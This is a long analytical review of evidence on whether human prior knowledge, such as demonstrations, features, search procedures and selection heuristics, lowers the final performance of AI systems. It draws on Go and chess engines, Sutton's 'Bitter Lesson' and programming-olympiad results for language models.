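# Does human prior knowledge lower the final performance of AI systems? The evidence beyond board games

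## What AlphaGo Zero showed and the ways human knowledge enters training

Most AI systems begin with some human knowledge of their task. Developers may show a system recordings of people doing the task, describe each situation to it in terms that experts find useful, or build an assumption about the task into the system's structure. Each of these is a prior, which is anything a system receives about a task before it learns from its own experience. A good prior speeds up early learning, but researchers disagree about its effect on final performance, the level a system reaches when further training brings little gain. The disagreement grew in October 2017, when the London laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games and beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had learned from human games.

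Those earlier versions began with imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person, or another system, doing the task. In Go, the demonstrations are game records, and the system learns to predict the move the player chose in each position. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Self-play is a form of RL in which the system's opponents or partners are copies of itself, so the opposition gets stronger as the system learns. Learning from scratch means RL that starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and uses no human examples.

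### How AlphaGo Zero trained

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program with two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in the board and its recent history, and outputs a probability p for every possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which makes 1,600 passes down a tree of possible moves from the current position. At each branch, the search takes the move with the highest score, which is the average evaluation found below that move so far plus an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger when the network gives the move a high probability, and it shrinks as the move is visited more often. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the result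 to update the averages along the path. After the last pass, the search converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π. These usually favour stronger moves than the network's original probabilities, p, because the search looks ahead.

The program plays on in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z = +1 or −1. Training then changes the weights θ so as to reduce

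(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference pulls the network's estimate toward the actual result. The logarithmic term pulls its move probabilities toward those of the search, and the final term keeps the weights from growing too large. A new network replaced the best one so far in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. Better networks made the search stronger, which gave the next network better moves to learn from.

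Search makes the program much stronger, even at the end of training. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

### The comparison with a network trained on human moves

Self-play was only one of the changes since the first AlphaGo, so DeepMind trained a second network with the same architecture on amateur games from the KGS data set. After three days, this network predicted the human's move in 60.4% of test positions, a record at the time. On professional games it scored 54.3%, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program played better Go than the network trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean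 squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's data tables (a sentence in the main text states the opposite).

Silver and colleagues concluded that pure RL "achieves much better asymptotic performance" (final performance) than training on human expert data. This is right for imitation alone. The imitator copied amateurs and never had the chance to improve through its own games, so one would expect its final performance to be limited. But most systems that use demonstrations start with imitation and then go on to RL. This experiment doesn't test whether the human start still lowers the result after long RL.

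### The match against AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Zero's best-known result is its 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This is poor evidence on whether human knowledge lowers final performance, because the two programs had different networks. When the DeepMind team trained several architectures on the same self-play games, switching to a residual network (a deep design from image recognition) added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more. These changes could explain much of the winning margin, regardless of any effect from human games.

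AlphaGo Master is much more similar to AlphaGo Zero, with the same network architecture, RL algorithm and search algorithm. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. In a tournament with five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858. In a separate match with two hours for each player, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11.

The ratings and the match agree. On the standard Elo scale, a player who is d points ahead should win a share of games equal to

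1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 5,185 − 4,858 = 327, the power of ten is about 0.15, so the expected share is 1/1.15, or about 87%. Winning 89 games out of 100 would imply a gap of about 363 points, and chance could easily explain the difference between 363 and 327 in a match of that length. AlphaGo Zero was clearly the stronger program at both fast and slow speeds.

It is harder to establish why Master was weaker, because it used three kinds of human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not. Its training started from human games. Its network received hand-made features, inputs that describe the position in terms Go programmers had found useful. It also used rollouts, quick games played to the end with a simpler policy to estimate who is ahead. Any of these could have weakened Master. Starting from human games might have kept self-play close to human habits, as people usually suppose. But rollouts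 take up thinking time and add their own errors to each evaluation, whatever the network has learned, and that would lower Master's rating even if the human games had done no harm. One of the three may even have helped, but by less than the others hurt. Silver and colleagues report no run that changes only whether training starts from human games.

They also did not show that AlphaGo Zero and Master matched in size and training. AlphaGo Zero's final network had 40 residual blocks, the repeated units of the design, and trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. The paper gives none of these figures for Master, and "the same architecture" could mean 40 blocks or the 20 blocks of the shorter three-day run. DeepMind's next paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports that its new program overtook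 the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after eight hours. A footnote adds that Master and AlphaGo Zero both trained for 100 times as long, or about 33 days. The two therefore probably trained for similar periods, though the footnote does not cover the number of games or the hardware used in training. In play, each ran on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips.

This evidence is best read as showing that strong Go does not require human games, and that the combined human knowledge in earlier versions did not help them enough to keep up with AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's public announcement went further than the evidence supports. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique was more powerful than earlier ones because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But the same announcement lists the removal of features, the merged network and the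 removal of rollouts as changes that each helped.

### What DeepMind still supplied

AlphaGo Zero started without strategy, but it had a good deal else. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game:

- The rules. The search used a perfect simulator of Go, so it always knew which moves were legal and what position would follow.
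- The scoring. Games ended under Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring that gives a definite result even when the players have not settled their borders.
- The grid. The input was a 19 × 19 image, and the network's layers suited that shape.
- The symmetries. A Go position keeps its value if someone rotates or reflects the board, so the team turned each training position into eight. The search also evaluated positions in randomly chosen orientations.

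The developers also took the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings with an automatic optimiser. But they left out a rule that every earlier program had used, which banned filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

AlphaZero, the subject of the paper with the footnote, used even less game-specific knowledge. DeepMind wanted one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Chess and shogi are not symmetric, so AlphaZero did not use symmetry, even in Go. It estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. It updated one network continually, without the 55% test, and used the same settings for all three games except for the amount of random exploration. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo, the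 shogi champion program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It did not play the 40-day version. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, points out that AlphaZero came out slightly ahead without exploiting the board's symmetries. But AlphaZero learned from 21 million games and AlphaGo Zero from 4.9 million, and AlphaZero's training steps covered twice as many positions. The result therefore shows that enough computation made the prior unnecessary, but not that the symmetries had been holding AlphaGo Zero back.

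### Where human knowledge enters

"Human knowledge" covers several quite different things in these programs, and an argument about one of them need not apply to the others.

| Kind of knowledge | What people supply | Example from board games |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Recorded examples of the task | The human games at the start of Master's training |
| Features | A description of the situation in expert terms | Inputs that mark which stones an opponent can capture |
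| Network structure | An inductive bias: a built-in assumption that makes some solutions easier to learn than others | Layers that treat the Go board as an image |
| Reward shaping | Extra rewards for steps that people think lead to the goal | A bonus for each captured chess piece, which AlphaZero did without |
| Hand-designed procedures | Rules for how the system searches, trains or acts | Master's rollouts |
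| The goal | A definition of success | The scoring rules of Go |

These categories overlap because the same knowledge can enter a system in different ways. AlphaGo Zero's developers put the board's symmetry into the training data and the search, but they could have built it into the network instead. Some kinds of knowledge also last longer than others. RL can overwrite what a network learned from demonstrations, while a feature or a search rule stays until somebody removes it.

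A small experiment with AlphaZero tested the effect of one piece of human knowledge, the spatial arrangement of moves. In chess, the developers arranged the possible moves in planes that match the board's layout, according to the square a piece leaves and the direction and distance it travels. They also tried a plain list of moves in both chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues report that training with the plain list was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical.

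The goal is the only item that every program needed. AlphaGo Zero could discard human opinion about good moves because the rules still determined who had won each game. Go is unusual in having rules that define success so clearly, which becomes important when a system has to learn human values.

### KataGo and Stockfish

Later Go and chess programs make it harder to conclude that human knowledge lowers final performance, because their developers kept some of it or added it back and built the strongest programs available.

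KataGo learns Go by self-play from random moves, with no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that it overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about one fiftieth of the computation (1.4 GPU-years against 74). Most of the saving came from general improvements to training, but some came from knowledge of Go. KataGo's network receives inputs that count a stone's liberties (the empty points next to its group) and mark regions that are safe whatever the opponent does. Other inputs show ladders, which are long forced chases that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, though they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

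Wu measured the value of each component of KataGo by training without it for about two days. The full program rated 1,329 on the experiment's own scale. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small endgame rules, it rated 1,168 and took 1.55 times as long as the full program to reach that rating. Go knowledge also enters through the training targets, because the network has to predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner. If a game is lost because the network misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction shows an error in that corner, whereas the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Removing these extra targets lowered the rating slightly more, to 1,139, which took 1.65 times as long to reach as it did with the full program.

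These results come from only two days of training, so they show a difference in learning speed but not whether the program without Go features would eventually have caught up or moved ahead. KataGo's later history is evidence against a crude version of the worry that human knowledge limits final performance. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo, which uses hand-engineered ladder inputs, as the strongest publicly available Go system of its day. It had by then trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, roughly thirty times the length of Wu's original run. If the features did limit KataGo, the limit was above the level any rival public program had reached.

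Chess provides a longer record of how learned components compare with human-written ones inside the same program. The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero evaluated positions with a formula written by experts, which added up scores for material, king safety, pawn structure and many other features, each multiplied by a tuned weight. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 Elo points in the first tests. The developers kept the formula unchanged for three more years, mainly for lopsided positions where its speed made up for its inaccuracy.

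The developers removed the formula in July 2023. In a note reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they explained that it made up about a quarter of the code and was no longer important to the engine's strength. They had hoped to get new network inputs or search ideas from it, but had not. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release with a fully neural evaluation.

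The project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the formula about 250 Elo points below the network at evaluating positions. Yet removing the formula made Stockfish very slightly weaker, by between 1.7 and 2.4 points across three tests of 100,000 games each. The human knowledge was no longer useful enough to justify maintaining, but it was not lowering the program's performance.

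Stockfish's search, meanwhile, is still largely designed by people. It uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that provably cannot affect the choice of move, and many shortcuts based on knowledge of chess. One shortcut assumes that giving up a turn is worse than making a good move, which is true except in a few special positions. According to the notes for Stockfish 16, programmers propose changes and test them on a network that can use tens of thousands of processor cores. People have also started designing features again, now as inputs to Stockfish's neural network. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released that September, added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers credit the pawn inputs with making the program stronger. However, they measured each release as a whole, at up to 46 and up to 44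 rating points over its predecessor, so it is unknown how much the features contributed.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* uses Stockfish to argue against the computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that general methods win in the long run. Stockfish's rival Leela learned chess from the rules alone through self-play on an enormous scale, yet Stockfish overtook it using a conventional alpha-beta search and a network hundreds of times smaller. The example has force, but Stockfish's advantage comes partly from knowledge of chess and partly from efficient engineering. On the best hardware it examines over 500 million positions a second, and alpha-beta search works for any two-player game of this type. Stockfish also relies partly on what Leela learned through self-play, because its developers train the current network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network.

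## The view that human knowledge holds systems back

### The argument from cheaper computing

Stockfish seems to challenge the thesis of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. His essay is the usual starting point for the view that human knowledge holds AI back.

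The argument starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computing available to them were fixed, in which case adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. That assumption is reasonable over a project of two or three years, but not over a career. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 2.8 times as much computing after three years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A program that can use a thousandfold increase will probably end up better than one that can't, even if it starts out much worse.

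Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computing power. A search can examine more possibilities on a faster machine, and a learning system can train on more data. Hand-written chess rules also run faster, but they contain no more chess knowledge until somebody adds to them.

Four cases support the argument:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search and special hardware. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were dismayed, and objected that people don't play that way.
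- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of Go to avoid search, and Sutton judges that work "irrelevant, or worse" once search became effective at scale. Self-play also mattered, because it let programs learn to evaluate positions.
- **Speech recognition.** In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer the most likely words behind a stretch of sound. Deep learning later took over with even less built-in knowledge.
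- **Computer vision.** Early systems looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Modern networks learn their own features and keep only a few assumptions, chiefly convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in the image.

The historical pattern is strong, but the winning systems also used human knowledge. Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so people must have supplied most of its judgement of positions. The speech systems learned from huge training sets of human speech. So in 2019 Sutton was objecting to knowledge that researchers design into a system, such as rules and features. He counted learning from large amounts of human data as a success for general methods.

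### Three claims in one lesson

Sutton sums up the history by saying that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but in the long run "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". That phrase covers three different claims:

- Built-in knowledge scales badly. Its benefit stays the same or shrinks as computing grows, while search and learning keep improving.
- It absorbs research effort. Time spent on encoding knowledge is not available for general methods, and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in.
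- It lowers the final result. A system with the knowledge ends up worse than the same system would have been without it.

Only the claim about the final result concerns degradation. Human knowledge can scale badly and take up years of work without making the finished program worse, as happened with Stockfish's hand-written formula. The four cases are good evidence on scaling and wasted effort but much weaker evidence on degradation, because each compares rival research programmes that differed in many ways. None compares the same system with and without human knowledge.

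Sutton suggests that human knowledge could lower a system's final performance because it tends to complicate methods in ways that can make it harder to use more computing power. For example, a rule that skips "bad" moves saves time on a slow machine, but on a fast one it might stop the search from finding a good move that the rule wrongly excludes. Whether this happens depends on the rule and on how easily later learning can override it.

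Sutton's recent statements are milder than the essay's reputation suggests. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it need not, in principle, conflict with learning. He said the conflict arises in practice because people who are fond of existing knowledge want it to win and so neglect research on learning.

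On language models, however, he came closer to saying that human knowledge limits the result. He called them a positive example of the bitter lesson because training on the internet let them make use of far more computation, but also a negative one, or one that may become negative, because the internet is finite and a system that depends on it will eventually run short of new things to learn.

### The case against relying on human data

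Silver and Sutton (2025) developed this concern into a general argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind and was once Sutton's student. They apply the argument to human examples and judgements as well as hand-written rules, which makes it broader than Sutton's 2019 argument.

They first argue that imitation can make a system competent at many human tasks, but the data that could still improve a strong system are running out, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. More human data would not be enough anyway, because existing knowledge does not include new theorems or technologies. A system that learns from its own actions avoids this shortage, in their view, because it generates harder and more useful data as it improves.

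Human judgement is another limit, because developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. If a model finds a strategy that is better than raters realise, they mark it down, and training makes the strategy less likely. Silver and Sutton call the resulting ceiling on performance "impenetrable" and want rewards to come from measured consequences instead.

Silver and Sutton also worry about AI systems learning to reason from people. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God. A system trained 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago would have used quantum mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making predictions and testing them against the world. A system that imitates people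 without making such tests keeps their errors. Silver and Sutton add that human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek has similarly suggested that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores.

The historical example can also support a more hopeful view of priors. The scientists who replaced Newtonian mechanics had all learned it first, but they were still able to improve on it because they went on to experiment. Silver and Sutton's warning is conditional in the same way, since the agent becomes an "echo chamber" only if it lacks contact with the world. The harder case is a system that starts with human knowledge and then gains a great deal of experience. Their argument gives a reason to expect experience to matter more and more, but it doesn't establish that starting with human knowledge permanently limits the system.

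AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics, learned from both human proofs and its own experience. The system writes proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker checks whether each step is valid. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more, so most of its training data came from experience. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Silver and Sutton do not compare it with a version that began without the human proofs.

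They also acknowledge why researchers turned to human data. RL had produced superhuman players of many games, but games were closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and the methods did not carry over to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Language models trained on human text could do a little of almost everything. By turning to these models, the field largely gave up systems that discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

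Silver and Sutton want to combine the two. Their proposed agents would learn over months or years, whereas most language models handle short, separate conversations. The agents would act through software and physical instruments as well as by producing text. They would plan with a world model, a learned predictor of the effects of their actions. A health assistant, for instance, could predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would change after joining a gym, observe what happened, and correct the model.

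### What Silver and Sutton are building

Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to set up Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to reach superintelligence through RL. Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026) that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. Four of the six senior researchers and managers it announced in September came from Google DeepMind.

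Ineffable Intelligence's plan is close to the purest form of this view. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual advances, without pre-training or imitation. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, so this is an interested party's statement of ambition. The company is also buying computing power on a large scale. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors.

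If a superlearner outperformed systems that start from human text, using similar computing power, that would be strong evidence that starting from human text held those systems back. A failure would be harder to interpret, because learning everything from scratch might eventually lead to a better result but take too long to be practical. Even a superlearner would need its developers to choose its reward.

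In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab (Cole, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026). Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed a thorough reworking (quoted in Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026).

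Oak Lab is based on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. No agent can store everything it might need, so it has to rely on approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent can find it only by continuing to learn.

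Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, experts would first have to work out what realistic echoes look like and write a program to produce them. A drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for the experts. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that self-driving car companies have trained very effectively in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators and fix them whenever they fail to match real driving, and that an agent ought to learn and correct its own simulator.

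NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, outlines a design. Every part of the agent learns continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. The agent builds up abstractions in five steps:

1. It constructs a feature, meaning some aspect of its situation that it can detect.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
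3. It learns an option, a way of behaving that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it follows the option.
5. It plans with that model.

A household robot might notice that doors can be open or closed, practise opening them, learn how long this takes and what happens as a result, and then treat "open the door" as a single step in a longer plan. In older systems, a programmer would have supplied the concept of a door and the routine for opening it.

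None of this requires the agent to start with nothing. Javed said in the interview that any amount of pre-training is fine, and that the real disagreement is over models whose weights stop changing once people start using them. Sutton expects future robots to begin as copies of experienced ones. Oak Lab mainly objects to agents that stop learning. Ineffable plans to do without human examples from the beginning, and only its approach depends on the idea that starting with them is undesirable.

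According to The Decoder, Sutton also argued in June 2026 that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it can imitate but cannot evaluate its own outputs. That is too strong, at least in programming, where RL has taught language models to test their own work. A system that learned to test its work this way provides the best recent evidence for Sutton's original lesson.

### OpenAI's programming systems

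OpenAI's o1 is a language model trained with RL to produce a long chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before its answer. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei et al., 2025) compares it with two successors, o1-ioi and o3. o1-ioi received further RL on programming problems and used a hand-designed procedure to choose which solutions to submit. o3 received still more RL and did not use that procedure.

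OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours for six problems worth 100 points each, with the points divided among subtasks. A grader runs each submission on hidden tests. It is a verifier, a procedure that reliably checks whether a result is right, but contestants may submit at most 50 solutions per problem. A system that can write thousands of programs therefore has to guess which 50 are best.

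The o1-ioi procedure made that choice as follows:

1. The developers split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 solutions for each one.
2. The model wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and other programs to check that the inputs obeyed the rules of the subtask. The procedure kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, up to 256 inputs per subtask.
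3. It ran every solution on these inputs and put solutions with identical outputs in the same cluster. Two programs that agree on hundreds of inputs are probably doing the same thing, so there is little point in submitting both early on.
4. It scored each solution using a learned estimate of quality and its errors on the public and generated tests. A cluster's score was the average for its members, minus a penalty for each solution already submitted from it. The developers tuned the weights of the penalties on earlier olympiads.
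5. It submitted the best solution from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. When it had solved a subtask, it stopped working on it and used the answer to rule out bad solutions to harder ones.

This is a lot of human knowledge about doing well in programming contests, and it worked. El-Kishky and colleagues measured its effect at the olympiad and in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website that rates its users.

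| System | Method of selection | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No special procedure | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | None on Codeforces; random choice at the IOI | 1807 | About 156 |
| o1-ioi | Reject solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | Full hand-designed procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | No hand-designed procedure on Codeforces; a simple rule at the IOI | 2724 | 395.64 |

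On Codeforces, the simplest part of the selection procedure, rejecting solutions that failed the public tests, provided 285 of the 407 points gained, or 70%. At the olympiad, the full procedure added 57 points to what random choice would have scored. But when the team allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had already written many of the solutions it needed, but the selection procedure had not chosen them.

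The developers gave o3 each olympiad problem whole, sampled about 1,000 solutions, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The more sophisticated checking took place within the model's own reasoning. When a fast solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility, which is far too slow for the contest but much easier to get right. It then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In one example, o3 tested its program on random strings of up to four letters before accepting it.

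o3 developed this routine during RL, and OpenAI's team had not designed it. It presumably emerged because solutions that passed such a check were more often correct and so earned more reward. The routine also does part of the job of the o1-ioi procedure, which compared programs by their outputs on generated inputs. The developers had used their understanding of the task to write that procedure, and it helped a weaker model. With more training, a stronger model developed its own version and scored far higher. This closely matches what *The Bitter Lesson* would predict.

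The learned skill was also useful elsewhere. Without a specialised strategy, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A procedure that splits problems into olympiad subtasks and rations 50 submissions is of little use on such problems.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing human knowledge. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1. The version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems was also trained on newer data, and the team used different prompts and sampled fewer solutions. Any of these differences could have changed the score, and the extra reinforcement learning very probably did. El-Kishky and colleagues show that a strong model can win gold without the full o1-ioi procedure, which supports the claim that hand-designed knowledge scales badly. But they do not report how o3 would have scored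 with that procedure, so their results do not show that it would have made o3 worse.

This case is also hard to use as evidence of degradation because the o1-ioi procedure couldn't have restricted what the model learned. It chose among solutions after the model had finished training, and it improved o1-ioi's own measured results in both contests.

### Designed procedures after o3

Later teams have continued to build designed procedures, with good results, which suggests that learned checking has not made them obsolete. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) ran a much better controlled comparison than OpenAI's. They had one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, write 5,000 solutions for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. They then applied several methods of choosing the 50 submissions per problem to the same pool of solutions.

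Choosing solutions at random scored 300.10 points. Choosing those with the longest reasoning, which is similar to OpenAI's rule for o3, scored 277.36. The team's own procedure, GenCluster, scored 446.75, enough for a gold medal. Like the o1-ioi procedure, it groups programs by their outputs on generated tests. The model then compares representatives of different clusters in a tournament, and GenCluster submits first from the clusters that win most often.

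The benefit of the design also increased with computation. GenCluster's score rose from 332.27 with 50 solutions per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. Human knowledge about a contest may scale badly when it consists of fixed answers, but this procedure, much of which Sutton would probably count as search, determines how the system uses additional computation.

A 2026 result seems at first to support designed procedures even more strongly. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained Ultra-CC, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model, and added a refinement loop called GenCorrect. Ultra-CC scored 304 points on the 2025 olympiad problems without the loop and 502 with it.

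GenCorrect runs for five rounds. In each one, the model writes up to 200 solutions to a problem, and the procedure selects 10 that differ as much as possible. It builds a set C of chosen solutions by repeatedly adding the candidate c that has the largest value of

min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)]

where sim(c, z) measures how similar two solutions are. This value is the distance from c to the nearest solution already in the set, so the rule keeps choosing whatever is least like the existing choices. Each chosen solution then becomes the centre of a cluster, and the procedure submits the most promising member of each cluster. The grader returns a score for every subtask. In the next round, the model sees the best scores so far and three of its earlier solutions, and tries to fill the gaps. Five rounds of 10 submissions use up the contest's limit of 50.

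The rise from 304 to 502 overstates the loop's contribution, because 304 is the average score from a single attempt at each problem. The first round, with 200 solutions and 10 submissions but no feedback, scored 343.9. When Ficek and colleagues gave the model 200 independent attempts and counted the best result on each subtask, it scored 505 without the loop. That score assumes that the grader can check all 200 attempts, which the contest rules don't allow. The loop made it possible to get almost the same score with 50 submissions, though these were chosen from up to 1,000 solutions per problem.

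Ficek and colleagues then prepared a special version for the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the contest, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, above the best contestant's 498.27. For the final round they brought back generated test inputs and programs to validate them, much as in o1-ioi. But they stopped dividing problems into subtasks by hand and let the model decide what to work on, which greatly reduced the number of solutions it had to write. In five later runs, the general procedure averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the special preparations may have made little difference.

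This result counts against Silver and Sutton's broad claim that human-centred training leaves agents unable to go beyond existing human knowledge. Ultra-CC began with human text and used a human-designed procedure, yet it beat every contestant. The result does not contradict their view that experience is essential, because Ultra-CC's initial weights came from a model trained by RL with verifiable rewards. In its final stage, it was trained on solutions written by another AI system, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation learning for language models.

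### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure the value of a selection procedure, researchers would compare a model's scores with and without it, keeping the model's weights, total computation, number of submissions and access to the grader's feedback the same. Samadi and colleagues come close by using one model and one pool of solutions, but their tournament uses extra computation to judge the programs. For GenCorrect, the most useful missing comparison is a run with 1,000 solutions and 50 submissions per problem in which the model never receives its earlier scores.

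Repeating such a test with increasingly strong models would show whether the procedure helps less as models improve. If the procedure added 150 points to a weak model's score and 5 to a strong one's, Sutton would be right that its value fades. But it would lower the final result only if the strong model scored better without it.

To test whether human knowledge restricts learning, researchers would need to run an experiment during training. They would start two copies of a model from the same weights and give them the same problems and the same amount of RL. One copy would train with the hand-designed procedure, and the other would have to develop its own checks. After both had stopped improving, they would test each copy with and without the procedure. If the copy trained with the procedure scored lower in both tests, the procedure would have kept the model from learning something better.

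## The views that human knowledge is needed, or that it depends

Language models are the hardest case for the view that human knowledge holds AI back, because they learn from far more of it than any earlier kind of system and can do far more. Some researchers conclude that the models' ability comes from human knowledge and that a system without it would end up weaker. Others think the answer depends on the setting, because the same prior can raise final performance in one and lower it in another.

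### Human knowledge as the source of ability

*The Bitter Lesson* warned researchers against building their own understanding of a task into a system. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that this warning doesn't cover the knowledge in training data. A large language model (LLM) may contain no hand-written grammar and still owe most of its ability to the people who wrote its training text. In her view, LLMs may work because of the scale of human data, not just computation.

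Her argument depends on a difference between text and game records. A Go program can generate as many games as its hardware allows by playing against itself. Its developers can choose which situations it learns from, and all of the information is equally reliable. No simulator can generate more text in this way. People have to write it, so developers have to train on what exists, and its quality depends on what the writers were trying to achieve.

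Rogers also thinks that hand-crafted knowledge has come back in a new form. Developers test different selections of training data and keep the ones that raise scores on chosen benchmarks. They now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern, where programmers used to write hundreds of rules. This covers the common cases well, because a small number of patterns make up much of language. But there are too many rare cases to collect, and developers don't know which ones they have missed.

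Rogers argues that training on text written by language models does not avoid reliance on human knowledge, because those models learned from the same knowledge. Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data, which Sequoia Capital quotes them as calling "a big mistake", but their reason is that no simulator can match the complexity of the world. Rogers's argument holds for text that nobody can check. With a verifier, however, a model can make a million attempts at a problem and keep the few that pass, which gives it information that was not in its training text. For example, a computer-checked proof of an open conjecture is synthetic text that contains new knowledge.

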